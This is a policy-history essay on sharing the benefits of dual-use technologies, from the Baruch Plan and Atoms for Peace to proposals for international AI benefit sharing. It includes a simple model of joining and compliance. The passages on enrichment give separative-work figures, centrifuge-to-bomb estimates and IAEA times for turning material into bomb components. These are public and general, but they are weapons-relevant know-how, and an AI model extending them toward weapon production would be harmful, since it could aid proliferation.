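# Sharing the benefits of dangerous technologies, from the Baruch Plan to advanced AI

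## What benefit sharing is, and what would count as success

Benefit sharing is an effort to give other countries access to a technology's gains sooner, or more widely, than the market would. Governments have practised it longest with nuclear technology. The United States proposed the first version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946, and President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme followed in 1953. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons and received a promise of help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. More recently, researchers, companies and governments have proposed similar bargains for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

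Nuclear technology and advanced AI are both dual-use, meaning they have peaceful uses and military or harmful ones. A supplier (the state that provides the technology) can therefore hardly help a recipient without also handing over some of the means to do harm. With nuclear technology, the harm governments fear most is proliferation, in which more states acquire nuclear weapons or the means to make them.

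Whether something counts as benefit sharing depends on what the market would have provided anyway. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines AI benefit sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate" international access to AI's benefits. A government that gets a reactor ten years early on a subsidised loan has received benefit sharing, while a utility that buys the same reactor at full price from one of several willing sellers has not. In a summary of the same work, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly released AI models hundreds of millions of times, so some AI sharing could be redundant.

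### Two purposes

Suppliers share for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is to help the recipient, for example with electricity or cancer treatment. The other is to get the recipient to agree, in exchange for the benefits, to avoid the dangerous use and let someone check that it does.

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing AI a little differently, into economic growth in poorer countries, the ability of those countries to steer their own technology, and the geopolitical interests of the states that host the leading AI companies. They call the first two altruistic. Restraint comes under geopolitics, because a state might get access to AI's benefits only if it joins a safety agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats sharing as a way to persuade states that are not at the forefront of AI to sign. But the geopolitical motive also includes winning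 allies and export markets, and a supplier competing for customers has less reason to cut one off.

The two purposes call for different designs. Help is most useful when the recipient can rely on it and build on it, but a supplier that wants restraint in return needs to keep something it can take away. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier's sudden withdrawal could leave a recipient more vulnerable than it was before the offer, and that strict conditions, such as a ban on developing competing AI models, could keep the recipient from developing its own abilities. That dependence gives leverage to a supplier seeking restraint, so an arrangement can succeed as arms control and fail as aid, or the reverse.

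### The technology

Reactors and bombs both run on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain such a reaction. All nuclear explosives need fissile material, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues point out in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, so efforts to control the bomb have mostly been efforts to control the material.

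The nuclear fuel cycle runs from mining uranium, through making and using fuel, to storing or reprocessing the spent fuel. Mined uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the fissile kind. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Suppliers worry about the two steps in the cycle that can yield bomb material.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and weapon designers prefer about 93 percent. Most of the work of reaching 93 percent is done by the time uranium reaches 5 percent, because most of the unwanted atoms are already gone. Natural uranium contains about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and 5 percent fuel contains 19. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear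 Bombs* (2026), calculates the work in separative work units, the standard measure of how much sorting an enrichment plant has to do. Producing a kilogram of 93 percent uranium takes about 202 units starting from natural uranium and 58 starting from 5 percent fuel, which means that 71 percent of the work is already done in the fuel. In 60 percent uranium, 97 percent of the work is already done.

The same machines can also enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. One large power reactor needs the output of about 2,900 modern centrifuges. By Holdren's figures, those centrifuges could instead enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 bombs of the crude "gun" type, or roughly twice as many of the more efficient implosion type.

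Reprocessing, the other sensitive step, extracts plutonium from used fuel. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays mixed with radioactive waste until a chemical plant separates it. A reactor without such a plant does not give its owner usable bomb material. Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. More generally, the US National Academies say in a workshop report that the equipment, materials and expertise behind a nuclear power plant may also form the basis of a weapons programme.

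How close a given material is to a bomb varies a great deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that it stays peaceful, works with a "significant quantity", the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium of 20 percent or more). The glossary also estimates how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn each material into metal bomb components:

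| Starting material | Time to bomb components |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxides or other unused compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent, such as ordinary reactor fuel | 3–12 months |

Supplying a country with reactor fuel is thus much less risky than building it an enrichment plant. Civil programmes have still produced large amounts of sensitive material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that states without nuclear weapons own about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium, 44.4 of them Japan's. That is nearly 5,900 significant quantities, all under safeguards.

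Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own counts and measurements, put seals on containers and leave cameras running. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, with nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals. According to the glossary, safeguards deter diversion "through the risk of early detection". They do not physically stop a government from taking the material.

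That risk varies from state to state. For 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and could conclude for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, which had also accepted the wider inspection rights of an "additional protocol", it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. Inspectors also need access, and according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has not let them inspect one of its enrichment plants or see the design. Detection may also come too late. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, which is several times the 7 to 10 days in the table for material that is already metal.

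Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that this boundary moves as the technology advances. Compute is the computing power used to train and run these systems. In practice, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), it means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them.

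### Four tests

Whether a sharing arrangement worked breaks down into four questions:

1. Did states agree to the arrangement, and did it last?
2. Did the benefits arrive?
3. Did states hold back because of them?
4. Did sharing itself increase the danger?

We can mostly answer the first two questions from treaty texts and budgets, but we need to compare what was delivered with both what was promised and what the recipient could have bought anyway. The second and fourth questions could be enough to judge an arrangement whose only purpose is to help.

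It is much harder to tell whether states held back *because* of the benefits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts 191 states that have joined the NPT, and nearly all of them have no nuclear weapons. But many of those states would not have built a bomb in any case, because they had no enemy that would justify one, had a nuclear-armed ally, or lacked the money and the engineers. To credit the benefits, one has to compare what a state did with what it would have done without the offer. Suppose that twenty states accept reactors and nineteen of them never build a bomb. If eighteen of those nineteen would have abstained anyway, twenty states received reactors and the offer restrained only one.

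Researchers can't observe what a state would have done without help, so they estimate it by comparing similar states with and without help, or by tracing what a government's leaders considered at the time. Comparisons between states can be biased in either direction. Suppliers prefer to help states they already trust, which makes help look more effective than it is. They may also make their most generous offers to the states closest to a bomb, which makes help look useless or even harmful.

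The danger from sharing also has to be measured against what would have happened without it. For AI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term marginal risk for the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The idea also applies fairly well to centrifuges. A supplier adds little danger by sharing a design the recipient could have got elsewhere within a year, but a lot if the gift saves fifteen years of work. Some of the danger may appear only after an agreement has lapsed, because engineers keep what they have learned.

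### When a state joins, and when it complies

A small model helps to show why the four answers can come apart. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state joins an arrangement if

*pB* − *R* > *V*

where *B* is the promised benefit, *p* the chance that the supplier delivers it, *R* the cost to the state of inspection and restriction, and *V* the value to it of going alone. Once inside, the state complies if

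*qL* > *V* + *S*

where *q* is the chance that inspectors catch it cheating, *L* is what it then loses, and *S* is the help that the shared technology gives to a forbidden programme.

If *B* = 10, *p* = 0.8, *R* = 2 and *V* = 5, joining is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, which is more than 5, so the state joins. If *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 12, the expected loss from cheating is also 6, and the state complies only if 6 > 5 + *S*, which requires *S* to be below 1. If *S* is 3, the state joins and then cheats. If it had planned to cheat from the start, it would have even more reason to join, because it would get the technology as well as the benefits.

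*B* does not appear in the compliance condition. Benefits already delivered, such as a finished reactor or engineers' degrees, do not affect the condition because the state keeps them whether or not it cheats. Only what others can still withdraw or impose counts towards *L*. For a state that violates the NPT, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists the loss of access to peaceful nuclear technology, diplomatic isolation and referral to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. The form of the benefit therefore matters. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and removes it after use, as Holdren describes, so Russia has something to withhold every year. If Russia had built Iran an enrichment plant instead, it would have had much less to withhold, and *S* would have been far larger.

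Changing one or two numbers at a time shows which levers do what:

| Change from the example | Does the state join? | It complies if *S* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes (6 > 5) | 1 |
| Benefit doubled, *B* = 20 | Yes (14 > 5) | 1 |
| Less reliable supplier, *p* = 0.6 | No (4 < 5) | – |
| Better inspection, *q* = 0.75 | Yes (6 > 5) | 4 |
| Better but more intrusive inspection, *q* = 0.75 and *R* = 4 | No (4 < 5) | – |

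Doubling the offer makes joining far more attractive but has no effect on compliance. If the extra benefit consists of sensitive technology, compliance gets worse because *S* goes up. At these values, the state joins only if it puts the chance of delivery above 70 percent. Dennis and colleagues raise the same concern about AI, where the leading states could renege.

Inspection is awkward to use because the access that raises *q* also tends to raise *R*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models the same two parts, voluntary entry and the deterrence of secret cheating, in a formal game between two rival countries that pause frontier AI development. In this game, cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. The harm to security may be larger. Coe and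 Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can itself threaten a state's security.

*V* appears in both conditions, which again raises the problem of the counterfactual. A state with *V* near zero has no use for the weapon and will join almost any arrangement and keep to it, so its restraint is very weak evidence that the benefits had any effect. States with a high *V* provide better evidence, but they are also the hardest to recruit.

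The model's worst fault is probably that it is static. *V* can rise if an alliance collapses, and *S* can grow as the recipient's engineers gain experience. In Gan's game, the two countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could reach the frontier faster and the other side would have less time to respond. In his worked example, the agreement can hold until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

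## The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan, 1944–1949

People were proposing to share nuclear technology before anyone had a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, and to open talks on controlling the weapon. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the most senior figures in American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing scientific information with all countries, under international inspection.

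Governments took up the idea after Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up the following month, and the United States needed a proposal for it. A committee chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (a government power and development agency), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. After about seven weeks Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

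### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. Under such a system, countries would run their own nuclear plants, promise not to build bombs, and let inspectors check. But most of the steps toward building a reactor are also steps toward building a bomb, so the inspectors would often have to judge what a government intended. A single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would also need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters.

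Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would work as inspectors, a job they compared to chasing bootleggers in a Prohibition squad. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and they could not look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants' main objection to relying on inspection was political. They thought that if every country ran its own enrichment plants, each would suspect its neighbours of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too, however many inspectors there were. They still wanted inspection, but in a much smaller role. The IAEA's present safeguards are fairly close to the arrangement they rejected, since governments own the plants and inspectors check them.

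### What the Authority would own

The consultants instead proposed a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all the world's useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal that can be turned into bomb material once there is enough uranium to start the process. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, because the consultants wanted it to be the first to learn of any new danger.

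Ownership by the Authority would have made cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority could mine uranium or run an enrichment plant, any other mine or plant would be a violation, which the consultants called a "red light". Inspectors would not have to establish whether it was for peaceful purposes, as they would if countries were allowed their own. A secret bomb programme would need a whole chain of such facilities, and the consultants thought no government could hide them all. If the Authority suspected something in a place it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court of Justice, which could ask the government to let the Authority in.

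National governments and private firms would keep the activities the consultants considered safe. These were the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research, and the operation of small research reactors and of power reactors that used up fissile material without producing more. The Authority would license the reactors and lease the fuel for them. Its engineers would visit often, mainly to give advice, and would also see what was going on. The reactors would need fresh fuel from time to time, which the Authority could always withhold.

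The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones. For every kilowatt a safe reactor produced, the Authority would have had to generate about one kilowatt in the dangerous reactors that made its fuel. About half of all nuclear power would therefore have come from an international monopoly.

### Denaturing

The safe power reactors also depended on denaturing, an idea of Oppenheimer's. An operator would mix the fissile isotope with another isotope of the same element that spoils the material for bombs but not for reactors. Isotopes of one element are chemically almost identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The consultants admitted that a country could still remove the denaturant with a complicated plant and a lot of skill. They estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

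Criticism came within weeks, including from General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced on 9 April that Groves had called together a group of the project's leading scientists to assess denaturing. The New York Times ran the story the next day under the headline "Denaturing Guard on Atom Not Sure". Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea of denaturing highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out.

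Denaturing works up to a point for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is in effect already denatured and cannot explode, but an enrichment plant can undo that with comparatively little further work. Denaturing works less well for plutonium, because the isotopic mixture from an ordinary power reactor can still make a bomb. Without denaturing, power reactors would have counted as dangerous, and countries could have done little for themselves beyond using tracers and running small research reactors.

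### Plants abroad, and a monopoly given up in stages

The consultants acknowledged that the Authority could not defend a plant against the country it stood in. They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, chiefly at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. The Authority would therefore have had to build enrichment plants or plutonium reactors in countries that had none, presumably including the Soviet Union. The world would have had early warning of a seizure, but if the arrangement had collapsed, several governments would have held the means to make bomb material.

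The United States would give up its monopoly step by step. The one fixed point in the order was that control of uranium and thorium came first, beginning with a geological survey of the world. Most of the rest was for negotiation. Information would also come out in stages:

1. Enough theory for the diplomats at the UN to judge the plan.
2. Most of the remaining science, once governments had founded the Authority.
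3. Industrial know-how, when the Authority was ready to run plants.
4. The design of the bomb, last of all.

Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. It stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or by any particular date. The American plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would still be ahead if the scheme broke down. This was meant to reassure Americans, but to Moscow it probably looked like a way to preserve the American lead.

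### The benefits and when they would have come

Barnard and colleagues thought that only a system built around the hopeful uses of atomic energy could succeed. Those uses would have reached other countries at very different times:

| Benefit | When it would have arrived |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | From the Authority's earliest days |
| Small research reactors | From the Authority's earliest days |
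| Electricity from reactors run by governments or firms | Not for several years, until the Authority had made enough fuel |
| The Authority's own large plants, on a country's territory | On a schedule still to be negotiated |
| The end of the American bomb monopoly | Late in the transition, at a date left open |

Even the experts expected the civilian benefits to be modest. A panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had advised the War Department that atomic energy would probably be worth more as a research tool than as a source of power. They expected it to supplement coal and oil and saw no prospect of using it in cars or aircraft, though they hoped it could help treat cancer.

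### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946. Historians differ over how much he changed the Acheson–Lilienthal report's plan. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, counts one major change, on enforcement. The report's consultants had left out penalties because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and he wanted to prevent the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China from using their UN Security Council vetoes to block it.

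Zaidi and Dafoe find the plan more hawkish and more business-friendly in other ways. For example, it left mining and refining to private companies, which the Authority would only license or inspect. They also point to the early survey of Soviet resources, which would have given the United States valuable information before it had given up much. Baruch inherited that problem from the consultants, who had already put the raw-materials survey first. But he made the American commitment more explicit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

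Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, though it was probably the least important issue. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought Baruch's demand on the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council. By then Baruch had told the American public so often that his demand was essential that it was hard for him to back down.

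The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would follow, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to see that countries kept the agreement, and the veto would apply to both. Gromyko's plan also offered shared knowledge, but only the United States had bombs, and it would have had to destroy them in return for promises that nobody could reliably check.

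The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes a letter of 12 October from the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation. He warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed adding international control with "special inspection bodies", and Stalin approved within two days. The bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

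On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report that included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A New York Herald Tribune story from that day, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, reported that Gromyko had again objected to losing the veto and was expected to oppose the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union could block it there, and the Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) follows the talks through a second report in September 1947 and a third in May 1948, in which the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate. The UN suspended the discussions in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

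### What the offer was worth to Stalin

In August 1945, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. If it succeeded, it would also give him reactors, isotopes and trained engineers, and no foreign agency would own them. Scientific help was also worth less than it seemed. Days after Hiroshima, the United States had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet spies supplied more information. The civilian offer was small compared with what the Soviet Union could get for itself, and the electricity would have come years later.

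The plan required large concessions from the Soviet Union early on. The Americans would have learned where to bomb from a survey of uranium deposits and the inspections that followed. The worry was reasonable, since General Curtis LeMay and others favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. Skobel'tsyn expected any international agency to be American in practice, and Pravda asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Wallace made a similar objection to Truman, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards, secrecy about its scientific progress and about its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both at once.

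Every term in the joining condition set out earlier counted against signing. The one benefit Stalin might have valued was the end of the American monopoly. Under the plan, he would have had to wait for that and trust the United States to deliver it, but he ended the monopoly himself in 1949 with his own bomb.

### Sincere support, cynical support and secrecy

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies, including AI. They were struck by how far such a radical idea got. The United States officially proposed to give up the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon ever made, while it was the only country that had it. But the plan's supporters differed in their motives and commitment. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, and so did most of the scientists who campaigned for it. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up Acheson's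 committee partly to keep atomic policy out of the hands of Congress. Baruch was only weakly committed, if at all, and preferred no deal to one with serious concessions.

By the middle of 1946 Truman had lost interest, and his administration was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed when the talks failed. The Soviet delegation also wanted propaganda, along with anything it could learn about the American programme. Hard-headed people had helped make international control official policy, but they abandoned it as soon as it seemed likely to require sacrifices.

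Secrecy also did less obvious damage by hiding how soon the American monopoly might end. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and hardly anyone could argue with him, because he controlled the information. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected it much sooner, but security rules kept them from making their case. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A monopoly that short was worth trading for almost anything useful, whereas one lasting twenty years would have been a great deal to give up.

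Military planners knew little more. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had only about seven by the end of that year.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the policymaking as "muddling through". Henry Stimson, Secretary of War until September 1945, at first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in exchange for atomic information. Less than a year later, he proposed a simple covenant, with no thought of how to enforce it. Baruch rewrote the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. The scientists who might have examined the plan more critically were busy lobbying for civilian control of atomic energy at home.

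### Could any version have succeeded?

Oppenheimer thought American diplomacy was partly to blame for the failure. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) quotes his view that the Baruch Plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Oppenheimer faulted the United States for working through UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for preaching openness while guarding its own secrets. Summerscales adds that the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the Acheson–Lilienthal report before they rejected Baruch's version. Wu also faults the United States for relying too heavily on a technical plan and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. On this view, a plan might have had a chance if it had avoided the quarrel over the veto and ended American bomb production earlier.

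Zaidi and Dafoe disagree. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it, and better diplomacy would have removed only some of them. Their most persuasive point is that any inspection scheme that gave the United States enough information to rule out a secret bomb would also have given it enough to threaten the Soviet state. They find it hard to imagine a scheme that avoided both the risk of a secret bomb and the threat to the Soviet state. They can picture success only in a very different world, for instance one where Stalin had died in late 1945, the two countries were equally strong, or they had less to fight over in Europe and Asia.

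The Soviet evidence mostly supports them. Stalin approved inspection bodies in November 1946, but the Wilson Center cautions that the attention he and Molotov gave to their position does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko had reasons to present Soviet policy as consistent, so his account is not decisive, but it fits with the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb, which continued throughout the negotiations.

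Oppenheimer's case is stronger for 1944 than for 1946. Had Roosevelt taken Bohr's advice, the United States and the Soviet Union would have talked while they were still wartime allies and before Stalin ordered his crash programme. Nobody can say whether that would have been enough. Stalin already had spies in the Manhattan Project, and he never much liked the idea of foreign inspectors.

Even a signed agreement might not have lasted. By the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was much more abundant than the consultants had thought. An Authority that relied on owning all the mines would have had to find more and more of them.

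### Britain and the Atomic Energy Act

While Baruch was offering to share atomic energy with the world, Congress was restricting what the United States could share. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. Most of the debate had been about whether civilians or soldiers should run the American programme. But the Act also tightly controlled "restricted data" and barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. It made no exception for Britain.

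Britain started the first concerted bomb programme, then sent its scientists to join the Manhattan Project as the junior partner. In return, it expected the partnership to continue. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war, for military and commercial purposes. They kept the agreement so secret that most American policymakers had never heard of it. Truman did not know of it when he took office, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that he ignored it once he found out.

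The British carried on alone, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led the design work with other veterans of the Manhattan Project. Britain made its plutonium in new reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, and exploded its first bomb off Australia in October 1952.

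Withholding fairly clearly failed to prevent a British bomb, but it is harder to say what difference the Act made. Prime Minister Clement Attlee's government had approved a plutonium reactor in December 1945, months before the Act, so Britain would probably have sought a bomb anyway. Some ministers wanted one for Britain's standing, and American help might not have changed their minds. The loss of that help did give them another argument, because Britain could no longer count on a share in the American programme.

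The Act may well have delayed Britain's bomb. Britain took more than six years from the signing of the Act to its first test, while the Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme. But Britain was short of money after the war, and the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had come with the British team, so Congress had more reason to be cautious about sharing with an ally than it knew in 1946.

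The United States also stopped sharing late, after British scientists had spent years working in the Manhattan Project. The law could not undo what they had learned. Once the United States had stopped helping, it also had little nuclear assistance left to bargain with. Both Britain and the Soviet Union had the bomb by December 1953, when President Eisenhower made a new offer of peaceful nuclear help to the world. In 1958, the year after Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs, Congress relaxed the law, and the United States and Britain resumed sharing weapon designs.

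## Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA, 1953–1967

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died that March. By then American officials had given up on anything like the Baruch Plan, because neither side could any longer prove that it had no hidden bombs or fissile material. Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allot it to other countries for peaceful use. Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, called the store a "bank". He wanted the material to help farmers and doctors, and especially to bring electricity to the "power-starved areas of the world".

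### The fissile bank

The same material would have served both aid and arms control. Nobody could use a kilogram of enriched uranium in a bomb while it was in the agency's vault, and a country with no enrichment plant could use it as reactor fuel. The scheme also avoided the dispute over inspection that had troubled the Baruch Plan. The agency had to measure what governments contributed, but it did not have to search the Soviet Union for material it had kept back, so the two sides could start immediately on a small scale.

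Equal contributions of fissile material would have taken a far larger share of the Soviet arsenal than of the American one. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) puts the American arsenal at 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet one at 50. If each side had contributed the material from 40 bombs, the United States would have had 1,160 left and the Soviet Union 10. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position.

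The plan also did nothing to limit production. Stockpiles would shrink only if governments contributed material faster than they produced it, and Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. By 1960 the United States had 18,700 warheads and the Soviet Union had 1,700. Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix", which could not make the two governments disarm when neither had decided to.

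### Aims and motives

Eisenhower gave four aims. He wanted to provide researchers everywhere with enough material for their experiments, begin reducing the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, show people that the great powers cared about more than armaments, and give the two sides something new to talk about. Only the second aim was strictly arms control, and the third was close to public relations.

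The speech was much gloomier at first. A panel under Oppenheimer had urged the government to be frank with Americans about the arms race, warning that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 100 key industrial targets. Eisenhower's chief speechwriter, C. D. Jackson, turned this into drafts that described little except atomic catastrophe. Eisenhower seems to have thought of a more hopeful proposal, a common pool, in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested what the Americans took for a hydrogen bomb.

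Trade and influence mattered too. American companies were beginning to fear losing customers to the British and the Canadians. Norway and the Netherlands, neither of which had taken part in the Manhattan Project, had a joint reactor running by 1951. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union was first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". Eisenhower could still be sincere about disarmament, but a government trying to win friends finds it awkward to impose strict conditions on them, and this awkwardness affected the programme more than his speech did.

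The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, saw the technical problem at once and complained to his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that the plan would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Dulles doubted this, and Gerard Smith, an American official who later led arms control talks, had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets asked how the United States proposed to stop the spread, the best answer Smith and his colleagues had was that "ways could be found".

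### Bilateral deals and the Geneva conference

Because the Soviet Union refused to take part, the United States saw little point in putting its own material under an agency's control. In November 1954 its UN ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency might act as a clearing house for requests and hold no fissile material. Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which removed much of the secrecy imposed by the 1946 Act and let the government sign nuclear cooperation agreements with individual countries. Turkey signed the first in May 1955. By the end of 1959, only two years after the IAEA opened, the United States had agreements with 42 countries.

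Knowledge spread faster than equipment. In August 1955 some 1,500 delegates met in Geneva for a US-proposed UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy and presented more than 1,000 papers. Governments competed to declassify information. France published the technology of reprocessing, which had been closely guarded, and afterwards only enrichment and bomb construction remained off limits. Governments that received reactors had to sign a promise about their use, but anyone could read the Geneva papers without promising anything, and no supplier could take them back.

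The Soviet Union joined the talks on the new agency in July 1955, and it too began to sign up customers, with 26 agreements by 1968. The suppliers asked for quite different things in return:

| Source of help | Promise of peaceful use | Inspection | Other hold on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under the 1954 Act | Yes | By Americans at first, with the IAEA usually meant to take over | Supply of enriched fuel |
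| Soviet Union | Yes | None | Used fuel had to go back to the Soviet Union |
| Canada, for India's CIRUS reactor | Yes | None by the IAEA | Little, since India could make its own fuel |
| The IAEA's own projects | Yes | By the IAEA | The IAEA could ask for the material back |

The Soviet Union took back the used fuel, and with it the plutonium inside. This probably did more to prevent a bomb than occasional inspections would have done, even though the Soviet terms look lax.

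By 1956, American officials knew that promoting nuclear technology conflicted with controlling it. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant, presumably for reprocessing, would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran international activities at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He decided against it because withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and, he thought, leave the market to suppliers who worried less about bombs.

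### The Statute

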